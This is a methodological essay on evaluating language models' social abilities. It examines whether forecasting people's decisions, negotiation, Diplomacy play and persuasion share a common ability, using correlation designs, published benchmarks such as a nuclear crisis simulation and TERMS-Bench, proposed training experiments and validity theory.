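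Six tests give fifteen pairwise correlations. The next table uses invented numbers to show the correlations to expect under three assumptions. In all three, each test correlates at 0.70 with general capability. In the fourth column, the three social tests also correlate at 0.40 with a separate social ability. In the last column, there is no social ability, but tests in the same format each correlate at 0.40 with a skill specific to that format.

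| Pair of tests | Number of pairs | General capability only | With social ability | With format skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both social, different formats | 3 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Both non-social, different formats | 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| One of each, same format | 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| One of each, different formats | 6 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If the claim about political strategy is right, scores on the three social tests should correlate across formats. Social forecasting should correlate more strongly with no-press Diplomacy than with the passive version, and more strongly with negotiation than with finding the fault in the machine. If only tests in the same format correlate unusually strongly, the format is the likelier explanation.

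Campbell and Fiske also wanted the correlations in the first row to be higher than those in the third, which may be too strict here. If social ability and format skills were both real and equally strong, the correlations in both rows would be 0.65, and this requirement would not be met even though social ability existed. The more useful comparison is between the first row and the fourth, where the tests share neither content nor format.

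That comparison could also mislead if the social tests depend more on general capability than the non-social ones do. If the social tests correlated with general capability at 0.80 and the non-social ones at 0.60, the first row would be 0.64 and the fourth 0.48, even without a separate social ability. But the second row would then be only 0.36. When general capability is the only thing the tests share, the first row multiplied by the second equals the square of the fourth (0.64 × 0.36 = 0.48²). With a separate social ability, the product is larger than the square. In the table, the product is 0.65 × 0.49 = 0.32 and the square is 0.49² = 0.24.

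Formats that look different may still share a scoring method or answer layout, so both should differ between columns. If the same language model graded the negotiations, the fault-finding and the forecasters' explanations, its preferences would affect all of those scores. It is safer to score forecasts against outcomes, games by the rules and negotiations by a payoff formula.

Evaluators can also measure the effect of the prompt by asking the same questions in several wordings. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theoretical framework in which an observed result is the sum of the trait, the method and random error, and paraphrases, assigned roles and translations count as different methods. It excludes logic, arithmetic and code because changing one character can change the whole meaning. The same is true of Diplomacy orders. But the approach works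 for forecasting questions, where rewording the prompt should barely change the probabilities.

The closest published studies report correlations only within the same kind of task. *GENSTRAT* compares games with games, while Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare forecasts with forecasts. The shared format could therefore explain part of each correlation.

An evaluator who can't run all six tests could leave out the two dialogue tests. The other four need only a set of labelled forecasting questions and one Diplomacy harness. They give one correlation between social tests in different formats, one between non-social tests in different formats, and two between tests that share neither content nor format. That is just enough to make the comparison, but with only one or two correlations of each kind, a single odd test could decide the result.

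## Experiments that measure prediction and success together

A correlation across models can't show that predicting people well makes a model better at dealing with them, because developers may have improved the two skills separately. Some experiments test for a causal link more directly by recording a model's predictions about its opponent during a game, giving it better information about the opponent, or training it to predict and then testing what else has changed.

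### Forecasts inside a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a simulated crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

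Each turn has three phases. A model first reflects on the crisis, the opponent and its own judgement. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it chooses a signal, which declares what it intends to do, and an action, which can differ from the signal. Both players choose at the same time.

The models pick from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gives each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models never see these numbers. A full-scale conventional assault counts as 80, for example, and a limited nuclear strike as 450. The side whose action has the higher number usually gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins outright.

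Forecast error is the average distance between the action a model predicted and the action its opponent took. The win-loss records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Forecast error | All games | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 8–4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 6–6 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 4–8 | 1–3 | 3–5 |

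GPT-5.2 was the second-best forecaster but won none of its open-ended games. Under deadlines it came first, and Claude, the best forecaster, came last. The forecast errors and these win records don't cover the same games, so comparing them doesn't show that accurate forecasting has little to do with winning. Payne's main text presents the errors as results from open-ended games, but an appendix table gives the same three figures for the whole tournament. The appendix is almost certainly right, because its forecasts add up to about 650, and two players making one forecast each per turn would make 658 in 329 turns. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed, which may be why the discrepancy was not corrected.

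The errors should therefore be compared with the records for all games, and on that comparison the three models rank in the same order by accuracy as by wins. This is only weak support for a link, because two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. Counting games instead of models adds little. The better forecaster won 11 of the 18 games, and coin tosses would do at least that well 24% of the time.

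Payne doesn't report forecast errors separately for the deadline games, so we can't tell whether Claude's forecasts got worse along with its results. They may have, because Payne describes both Claude and Gemini badly misreading GPT-5.2 in those games. The code and full results are public, so an evaluator could calculate the errors for those games.

Even then, a model with a low average error can be badly wrong on the one forecast that matters. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points and expected it to make a nuclear demonstration (scored as 250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic nuclear strikes (scored as 850) and won the game. Claude's forecast was 600 too low. If its ten earlier forecasts had each been off by 30, its average error for the game would have been 82, slightly lower than its tournament average.

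### What the forecast errors depend on

The three errors aren't strictly comparable, because each model faced a different set of opponents and some opponents are easier to predict. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models in game-theory scenarios. After seeing how a model behaved in 5 to 10 scenarios, the paper's method could explain 51% of the variation in its behaviour in new ones on average, and up to 70% in the best case.

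For this reason, GPT-5.2's error of 97 probably makes it look more accurate than it is. Its game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125 on Payne's scale. That game supplied 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts, and those 80 must have been fairly easy. If they were off by 20 points on average (a guess), GPT-5.2's error against the other two models was about 128, closer to Gemini's 149 than to Claude's 85.

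Forecast error also depends on the scale. Most neighbouring conventional actions are 10 points apart, while neighbouring nuclear strikes can be 150 apart, so a forecast that is one step off adds much more error in a violent game than in a quiet one.

Some prediction errors were unavoidable. When a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents, of which there were 46 in 21 games, could only escalate the conflict. Opponents saw only the escalated action. If Payne measured prediction errors against that action, the accidents would also make models appear to underestimate their opponents.

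In a game that rewards the more aggressive side, underestimating an opponent presumably does more harm than overestimating one. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated them by 55 and Claude by 6. Severe underestimates, of 200 points or more, made up 11% of GPT-5.2's forecasts, 8% of Gemini's and 6% of Claude's. Ranking the models by severe underestimates gives the same order as their results in the open-ended games. I think this is weak evidence, because with only three models and several ways of measuring error, at least one measure is likely to match any given result.

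### Misreading or restraint?

GPT-5.2 may have lost its open-ended games because it was reluctant to escalate rather than because it forecast poorly. Its average action was 78 in those games and 200 under deadlines, while Claude's and Gemini's averages hardly changed. If GPT-5.2 correctly forecasts that Claude will move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but responds with a conventional assault (80), it still loses territory. Willingness to escalate is partly a disposition, and under these rules a restrained model will lose however well it predicts its opponent's moves.

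The models may not have known how much territory mattered, either. Payne assumed that they would pursue their state's security, but acknowledges that the code doesn't make this explicit. One of the deadline scenarios specifies that whoever holds more territory on turn 15 wins everything. In a game with that scenario, GPT-5.2 reasoned on the last turn that it was behind and had no turns left to recover, then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. So the deadline scenarios changed the stated stakes as well as the time available, and Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate their effects.

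An evaluator could test both explanations by giving GPT-5.2 perfect forecasts. Since the players choose simultaneously, the software could collect Claude's action first and pass it to GPT-5.2 as a forecast. If GPT-5.2 still kept losing, mispredicting Claude would not be its main problem. If it started to win, better prediction would have caused the improvement.

Analysing the existing turns would take less work but be much less convincing. Models tend to underestimate how much an opponent will escalate on the turns when it escalates sharply, and the rules give territory to the side that escalates more. Forecast errors and lost territory would therefore be correlated even if the models' forecasts had no effect on their moves.

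### Bargaining with a counterpart whose traits are known

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal opponents by having every model bargain with the same computer program. A buyer and a seller negotiate a single price. The program has a hidden reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas determine its offers from these traits and the course of the negotiation, and GPT-5.2 only puts the decisions into words. Because the evaluators know the hidden traits, they can check whether a model has worked them out.

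Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations. In every round, the model sent a message, made a decision and reported its beliefs about three hidden traits. The belief error is the average of its errors on those traits, using a Brier score for stance. The surplus column is the share of the joint gain that the model won in the 1,200 negotiations where a worthwhile deal was possible, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

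| Model | Surplus | Belief error | Rank, surplus | Rank, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 0.222 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 0.218 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 0.229 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.640 | 0.260 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.639 | 0.271 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.618 | 0.228 | 6 | 4= |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 0.228 | 7 | 4= |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 0.237 | 8 | 8 |
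| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 0.212 | 9 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.597 | 0.236 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 0.242 | 11 | 9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 0.247 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 0.251 | 13 | 11 |

Models with more accurate beliefs tended to win more surplus, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.36, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.76. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and came ninth in surplus, while Gemini-3.1-Pro had the least accurate beliefs and came fifth. Measurement noise does not explain the low correlation, because the published margins of error imply a reliability of about 0.93 for the belief errors and higher for surplus.

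The correlation depends heavily on Google's two models, Gemma and Gemini, and rises to 0.75 without them. That doesn't justify excluding them, but the table doesn't prove that reading a counterpart and profiting from it are nearly unrelated.

The belief error may also be a poor measure of how well a model understands its counterpart. Each round of offers provides new evidence, yet no frontier model's error fell over ten rounds, and some models' errors rose. The differences between models may therefore come largely from their starting guesses. Errors about stance contributed most to the total, although the reservation value is what limits the price. A model may also base its offers on something other than the beliefs it reports.

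A negotiator can do fairly well without any beliefs about the other side. A rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer won 0.387 of the surplus, about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. The other twelve models beat the rule, so they must have done something more useful than conceding at a fixed rate, but they may not have inferred anything about the program they were negotiating with.

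### What happens when a model knows more

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models information about the hidden traits. In one condition, the model received the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the traits, given the negotiation so far. In another, it learned the actual traits. The researchers compared each model's normal performance with that of an optimal strategy calculated for this simulator. The table shows how much of the gap between the two each step closed. Each row adds up to 100%, so the figures within it are not independent.

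| Model | Given exact probabilities | Then given the actual traits | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.7's negative gap means it did better than the calculated strategy, which was possible because the calculation used a simplified set of values.

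The three stronger models negotiated much better when they knew the counterpart's traits. This is the best evidence so far that understanding the other side can cause a model to negotiate better. But most of the benefit came from knowing the traits with certainty. Perfect inference from the available evidence closed at most 18% of the gap between not knowing the traits and knowing them, either because the offers and messages reveal too little or because models use probabilities less well than facts. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even when it knew the traits, so its weakness was in choosing offers rather than in reading the counterpart.

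Inference might be worth more in a negotiation over several issues, where knowing the other side's priorities also reveals trades that benefit both.

Information about the counterpart can even hurt a model's results. In some negotiations, the wording of the program's messages reflected its stance, and in others it revealed little. All thirteen models won less surplus when the messages were informative. The drop ranged from 0.009 to 0.063 and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues explain that friendly messages led models to concede too much, while pressure made their play brittle. A model could therefore correctly recognise a friendly counterpart and do worse as a result. The drop was smaller for all eleven models tested in a second version that used price data for real Amazon products, probably because the market price gave them a more reliable reference point.

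### Training models to forecast

Another way to change prediction is to train a model to forecast better, then test whether it also negotiates or plays strategy games better. Developers already know how to improve forecasting through training. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes how Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the betting platform Polymarket. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that led to high rewards. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, so more accurate probabilities received higher rewards. The model's accuracy rose substantially.

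*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that an ensemble trained on outcomes beat the frontier reasoning models of the time on both accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events). Its predictions were good enough to make money on prediction markets.

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to train a model on its own forecasts. The model wrote two lines of reasoning about the same question, each ending in a probability. Once the outcome was known, the researchers ranked the pair by which probability was closer to it and trained the model on the ranking. They also trained control models on randomised labels. These models saw additional material too but couldn't learn from the outcomes, so comparing them with the main model isolates the effect of the outcomes.

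Open-ended questions might teach a model more about people than yes-or-no questions do. To answer "Who will be the next finance minister?", a model must think of candidates and consider who would appoint them, whereas a yes-or-no question supplies the name. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) cites a paper on open-ended forecasting, *Scaling open-ended reasoning to predict the future*.

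The gains described here are all in forecasting, so they don't show whether a trained model would also bargain better. A model can improve its Brier score a great deal just by becoming less overconfident. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.25. If it learns to answer 0.7 instead, its score improves to 0.21. That improvement of 0.04 is more than twice the yearly progress that Bastani and colleagues found among the best models on ForecastBench. But the model would have learned nothing about why the events happen, so it would have no new insight to use in a negotiation.

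What a model can do during training also matters. Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed prompt containing information they had already collected. *FutureWorld* treats this as a limitation, because the model never learns to search, and proposes training agents that look for information themselves. For a test of transfer, though, the fixed prompt is an advantage, because a model that learned to search better could forecast better without getting better at judging people.

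### Training models on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in a different direction, from games to reasoning. They trained small models by having each one play against a continually updated copy of itself, and rewarded only the final result. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a very simple form of poker) and a basic negotiation game.

Playing these games improved the models' reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight benchmarks, although the training included no material from them. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found examples of the models applying methods from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

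Self-play might well improve forecasting, because forecasters also need expected values and probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested their models on the eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, and on seven games that the models had not trained on, but not on forecasting. They report that performance also improved on the new games, so some skill carries over from game to game.

Better forecasts after self-play alone would not show that the model had learned to understand other players. Poker alone brought the Qwen model to 43.4%, so the other two games, including the negotiation, added only about one point. The gains in mathematics also suggest that much of what the model learned was general reasoning. Some of it may have been even more basic, such as working through a problem before answering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, gained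 only 2 points.

### A training experiment with controls

To find out whether learning to predict people makes a model a better negotiator, an evaluator could take one open-weight model and train three versions of it:

- The social version forecasts decisions by identifiable people and organisations, and earns rewards based on what they actually decided.
- The non-social version forecasts rainfall, river levels and share indices, with the same number of questions, prompts of the same length and the same reward.
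- The shuffled version gets the social questions again, but the evaluator has randomly reassigned the outcomes among them.

The shuffled version is given the same news as the social version and gets the same practice with the answer format. It can also learn how often such events happen overall, because shuffling doesn't change the proportion of questions that resolve as yes. The non-social version learns from real outcomes, so it can become better calibrated. Only the social version gets accurate feedback about what people and organisations do.

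All three versions and the original model would then take the same tests. These invented results show the pattern that would support the claim. Joint gain comes from a negotiation over several issues.

| Version | Brier score, new social questions | Brier score, new non-social questions | Joint gain, % of maximum | Mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.22 | 70 | 60 |
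| Social | 0.18 | 0.21 | 76 | 60 |
| Non-social | 0.21 | 0.18 | 71 | 60 |
| Shuffled | 0.22 | 0.22 | 70 | 60 |

The social version's joint gain is 6 points higher than the original model's. The non-social version improved by only 1 point, so learning to forecast people accounts for about 5 of the 6 points. If both versions had improved by 6 points, better calibration or more careful reasoning would be the more likely cause. No-press Diplomacy would be a good additional test.

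The evaluator should check the forecasting columns first. If the social version is no better than the others at new social questions, the training has failed and the negotiation results can't test the claim. The training questions must also be about events after the model's original training data ends. Otherwise, the model could earn rewards by reproducing outcomes reported in that data.

Repeating the training matters more than running extra negotiations, because two runs of the same training can produce noticeably different models. If joint gain varies between runs of the same version with a standard deviation of 3 points, the evaluator would need about seven runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between versions.

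A small model would cost less but might give a misleading result. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from being told its counterpart's traits, so a similarly capable model might learn to predict people better without being able to use the predictions. A sensible choice would be a model that has been shown to bargain better when it is told the other side's traits.

The experiment could also be run in reverse, using Liu and colleagues' public code. An evaluator could train one version of a model only on the negotiation game and another only on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information, then give both the same social forecasting questions. If both improved equally, better general reasoning would be the simplest explanation. A larger improvement in the version trained on negotiation would suggest that it had learned something about predicting people.

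## How to read a strong, weak or mixed correlation

Most evaluators won't run a training experiment, so they will have to interpret a few correlations between test scores. If models that forecast well also negotiate well, the cause may be a shared ability to model people, general capability or a shared test format. If the scores correlate weakly, the tests may depend mostly on different skills.

### What each explanation predicts

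The table shows what to expect from forecasting and negotiation scores if only one of these explanations is true. The last column refers to the experiment in which an evaluator trains versions of a model on social questions, non-social questions and shuffled outcomes.

| Explanation | Raw correlation | Partial correlation | Social and non-social questions | Effect of training on negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
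| Shared social modelling | High | Positive | Social questions agree more closely with negotiation | Social training helps most |
| General capability only | High | About zero | Both agree equally | Social and non-social training help equally, or neither helps |
| Separate skills | Low | About zero | Neither agrees much | Neither helps |
| Shared format only | High if the formats match, otherwise low | Positive if the formats match | Both agree equally | Shuffled outcomes help as much as real ones |

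The last two columns are the most useful, because only shared social modelling predicts a difference between social and non-social content. The partial correlation is less reliable, because controlling for general capability can also remove the effect of social modelling. Several explanations may each be partly true.

### A strong raw correlation

A strong raw correlation is good evidence against separate skills, but it barely distinguishes shared social modelling from general capability. Suppose forecasting and negotiation scores correlate at 0.70 across 15 models, and each correlates with general capability at 0.80. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 between the two tests. Adding a shared ability strong enough to produce a partial correlation of 0.40 would raise that to 0.78 (0.64 + 0.40 × 0.36).

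The observed correlation of 0.70 lies between the two predictions. To compare the two explanations, the evaluator can calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one than under the other. Here the ratio is 1.15 to 1 in favour of general capability, which is almost no evidence. Even a correlation of 0.80 would favour the shared ability by only 2 to 1.

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench. Models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on IntelliBench, so its makers claim that it measures general intelligence. But if the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. All the benchmarks may reflect only model size and the amount of training data.

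Some evidence suggests that negotiation results follow general capability. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), models haggled in a buying and selling game. Those with higher scores on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, generally won more often and got better prices, though the correlation was imperfect. The models tested were old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the pattern may be different for newer models.

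### How much a partial correlation is worth

Suppose the evaluator controls for general capability and finds a partial correlation of 0.3. If shared social modelling predicts 0.4 and general capability alone predicts zero, the result seems to favour shared social modelling. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of models, *n*.

On Fisher's scale, 0.3 becomes 0.310 and 0.4 becomes 0.424, and the standard error is 1 / √(*n* − 4). The likelihood ratio is then:

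exp(½ × (*n* − 4) × (0.310² − (0.310 − 0.424)²)) = exp(0.0415 × (*n* − 4))

The table also gives the power, which is the chance that a study of this size would find a partial correlation significantly different from zero if the true value were 0.3.

| Unrelated models | Ratio in favour of a shared ability | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.6 to 1 | 18% |
| 30 | 2.9 to 1 | 35% |
| 50 | 6.7 to 1 | 56% |
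| 86 | 30 to 1 | 80% |

If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability of a shared ability rises to 61% after seeing results from 15 models and 97% after seeing results from 86. If that probability starts at 20%, it rises to 28% with 15 models and 88% with 86.

The usual target of 80% power requires ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.310)² + 4, or about 86 models. Researchers are unlikely to find 86 unrelated models worth testing, since even Lee and colleagues had only 30.

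The figure of 0.4 is a guess, but the ratios would be almost the same if we expected a shared ability to produce a correlation of 0.2, because 0.3 is about equally far from both. The ratios depend much more on the assumption that general capability alone would produce a correlation of zero, which is true only if the evaluator's index measures general capability perfectly.

If the index in the earlier example has a reliability of 0.9, general capability alone produces a partial correlation of 0.15, and adding a shared ability raises it to 0.49 instead of 0.40. The observed 0.3 is now closer to 0.15 than to 0.49, so the result from 86 models favours general capability alone by 3 to 1. Because such a small flaw in the index can reverse the conclusion, evaluators should work out what each explanation predicts for their index before they calculate a ratio.

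Even a real partial correlation of 0.3 would be modest. One score would account for only 9% of the variation left in the other after removing general capability. Cronbach and Meehl warned that rejecting the null hypothesis is not enough, and that researchers must also state how much of the score reflects the construct.

### A weak correlation

A weak correlation does not rule out a shared ability, because faults in the tests can easily hide one. In the earlier example of attenuation, noise lowered a true correlation of 0.70 between forecasting and negotiation to an expected 0.44. Suppose that refusals and cautious dispositions unrelated to forecasting also account for a quarter of the repeatable variance in negotiation scores. The expected correlation then falls to 0.44 × √0.75 = 0.38. With 15 unrelated models, about one study in four would report a correlation below 0.2.

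An evaluator can check for most of these faults. They can estimate the noise by splitting the games in half, and they can easily measure the refusal rate. To see whether caution matters, they can tell every model how much each outcome is worth and check whether the ranking changes.

A score that measures the wrong thing is harder to notice. Cronbach and Meehl describe "empathy" tests in which a judge briefly observed somebody and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so they were not evidence that the judge could read a particular person. Scores for forecasting political decisions could have the same fault. A model that assumes governments usually delay might do well on social questions without understanding any one government, and that assumption would help little in a negotiation.

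A weak correlation counts against a shared ability if both tests are reliable. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.9 and thirty unrelated models give a correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval then runs from −0.27 to 0.44. Correcting the upper limit for noise raises it only to 0.49, so a true correlation of 0.70 would be very unlikely. This result would also be evidence against the view that general capability dominates both tests, and the best explanation would be that they measure separate skills.

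### A mixed result

Most results will probably be mixed, with forecasting scores correlating with some tests but not others. If they correlate with no-press Diplomacy and negotiation but not with persuasion, models may share an ability to predict choices, while persuasion may depend more on how many facts a model can produce. If they correlate only with other question-answering tests, the shared format is a likelier explanation than a shared ability. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

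Evaluators should write down the pattern of correlations they expect before seeing the results, because a mixed pattern is easy to explain afterwards even if it arose by chance. Six tests give fifteen correlations. If the tests were unrelated and the correlations independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one correlation was significant at the 5% level.

*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mixed result. It uses 200 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In each thread, the original poster had answered two replies and given a delta to only one.

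For the forecasting test, a model read the post and one reply, then predicted the belief, emotion and intent that the poster would express next. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. For the other test, the model rated how persuasive the two replies were, and Zamani and colleagues counted the higher rating as its choice of the reply that had won the delta. Guessing would score 50%. These are six of the fifteen entries, with forecasting accuracy averaged over belief, emotion and intent:

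| Model | Forecasting, % correct | Choosing the persuasive reply, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-397B, with reasoning | 67.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-397B, without reasoning | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-27B | 50.1 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 41.7 | 60.5 |

Across all fifteen entries, the two scores correlate at 0.60 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.85). Without DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correlation rises to 0.76. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best of the three DeepSeek models at forecasting and the worst at choosing replies. Zamani and colleagues suggest it has a specific weakness in comparing arguments. That may be right, but its 7-point gap from the best DeepSeek model is only about one and a half standard errors.

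The true correlation may be stronger than the measured one, because noise in the scores weakens it. With only 200 threads, chance could account for nearly half the variance in the choosing scores, for a reliability of about 0.54. Correcting for noise in both tests would then raise the correlation to about 0.8.

General capability could explain the correlation instead, because both scores mostly rise with model size. The names of the nine Gemma and Qwen entries include their sizes, and controlling for size among these entries lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.59. That is still high, but the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.91, and the nine entries come from only six models made by two developers. Size is also a poor proxy for general capability.

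The two tests also have a lot in common besides social skill. They use the same threads, and choosing the reply that changed somebody's mind is a prediction about that person. No model had to write anything persuasive. Length may also have helped the models choose, because the successful replies were 56% longer on average. When Zamani and colleagues removed the 33 threads with the most extreme differences in length, every model became slightly less accurate, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

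Comparing the same model with reasoning off and on is a small experiment. In the largest Qwen model, turning reasoning on raised accuracy in predicting emotions from 41% to 49% but lowered accuracy in choosing replies from 76% to 73%. Although the drop is well within the noise, the better emotion predictions came with no visible improvement in choosing replies.

Three computer science students also took both tests. The best forecaster came second at choosing replies, but each student saw only 20 pairs, so we can't conclude much about people from their results. The study gives some evidence that the skills aren't separate, but it can't distinguish between the other explanations. A useful next step would be to have the same models write replies and measure whether people change their minds.

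### Does social modelling have to exist?

Psychologists disagree about whether results that fit the pattern for shared social modelling would be enough to show that a test measures it.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations among constructs and between constructs and things that researchers can observe. Here, the network might include the expectations that negotiation scores correlate more strongly with social forecasting scores than with mathematics scores, and that learning to forecast people's decisions makes a model a better bargainer. If the results fit these expectations, researchers can keep using the construct, though Cronbach and Meehl say that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

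"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" supports adding a construct to a network of laws if it leads to new predictions that observations confirm, or if it explains the same observations with fewer laws. By that standard, social modelling belongs in the network only if it predicts something that general capability does not.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden wrote, in a line that Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they say a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. In their view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

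Suppose that 86 unrelated models, tested in several formats and with a good index of general capability, showed every correlation that shared social modelling predicts. Cronbach and Meehl would probably accept the construct for now. Borsboom and colleagues would not, because something else could produce the same pattern. For example, developers who train on a lot of political analysis might also train on a lot of negotiation transcripts. Their models would be good at both forecasting and negotiating even if the two skills had nothing to do with each other inside the model.

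To satisfy Borsboom and colleagues, researchers would need to change the ability and show that the scores change as a result. They might find the part of a model that represents what an opponent wants, then suppress it. If the model became worse at both forecasting decisions and bargaining, but stayed as good at forecasting rainfall, that would be strong evidence that the first two skills share a cause. The training experiment is a step in this direction, though training could change several things at once.

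Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have theory of mind as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways we associate with it. Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. He argues that if we refused to talk about capabilities until researchers found more, we would lose language that people find useful for describing and predicting what models do.

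He also replies to the complaint about correlations. If a common cause exists, it should produce correlations, so their absence counts against the construct. If there is no common cause, results that fit the network still partly justify describing models in psychological terms.

For the network approach, Freiesleben recommends starting from an established theory of human abilities, but this works better for reasoning than for social modelling. Thorndike's data did not show a separate social ability even in people, so evaluators have no well-tested network to borrow. Freiesleben also gives an example network in which reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated. Nearly all benchmark scores correlate in language models, so a network for them should predict that less related abilities correlate more weakly, rather than not at all.

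The standard of evidence depends on the evaluator's goal. A stable correlation is enough to predict which models negotiate well, whatever causes it. But an evaluator who hopes to make a model less manipulative by weakening its social modelling needs evidence that social modelling contributes to manipulation, because otherwise the intervention might have no effect.

### Can a low forecasting score clear a model?

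A developer might want to skip persuasion tests for models that forecast poorly. Freiesleben describes a third view of validity, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, that suits this decision better. In this view, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies what people infer from a score and what they do with it, taking into account the consequences of being wrong.

Suppose forecasting scores and persuasiveness are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.7, which is optimistic. Among models with average forecasting scores, mean persuasiveness is also average, and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71 times that of all models. A model in this group must therefore be 1 / 0.71 = 1.40 of the group's standard deviations above average to be one standard deviation above average among all models. The chance that it is at least that persuasive is 8%, compared with 16% for a model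 chosen at random.

This table gives the chance that a model is more than one standard deviation above average at persuasion:

| Correlation | Forecasting one standard deviation below average | Average forecasting | Forecasting one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 15% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 8% | 34% |

If an average forecaster has an 8% chance of being very persuasive, a developer that clears twelve of them without testing their persuasiveness should expect to miss about one very persuasive model. A developer that tested only above-average forecasters would miss about 8% of the very persuasive models if forecasting and persuasion had a correlation of 0.7, and about 26% if the correlation were 0.4.

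The bottom left cell shows that a poor forecaster has only a 1% chance of being very persuasive, but this is reassuring only if the correlation is 0.7, which nobody has found. That correlation would also have to hold for the new model, and later training can make a model more persuasive without improving its forecasts. A poor forecasting score could also come from a formatting fault or badly calibrated probabilities.

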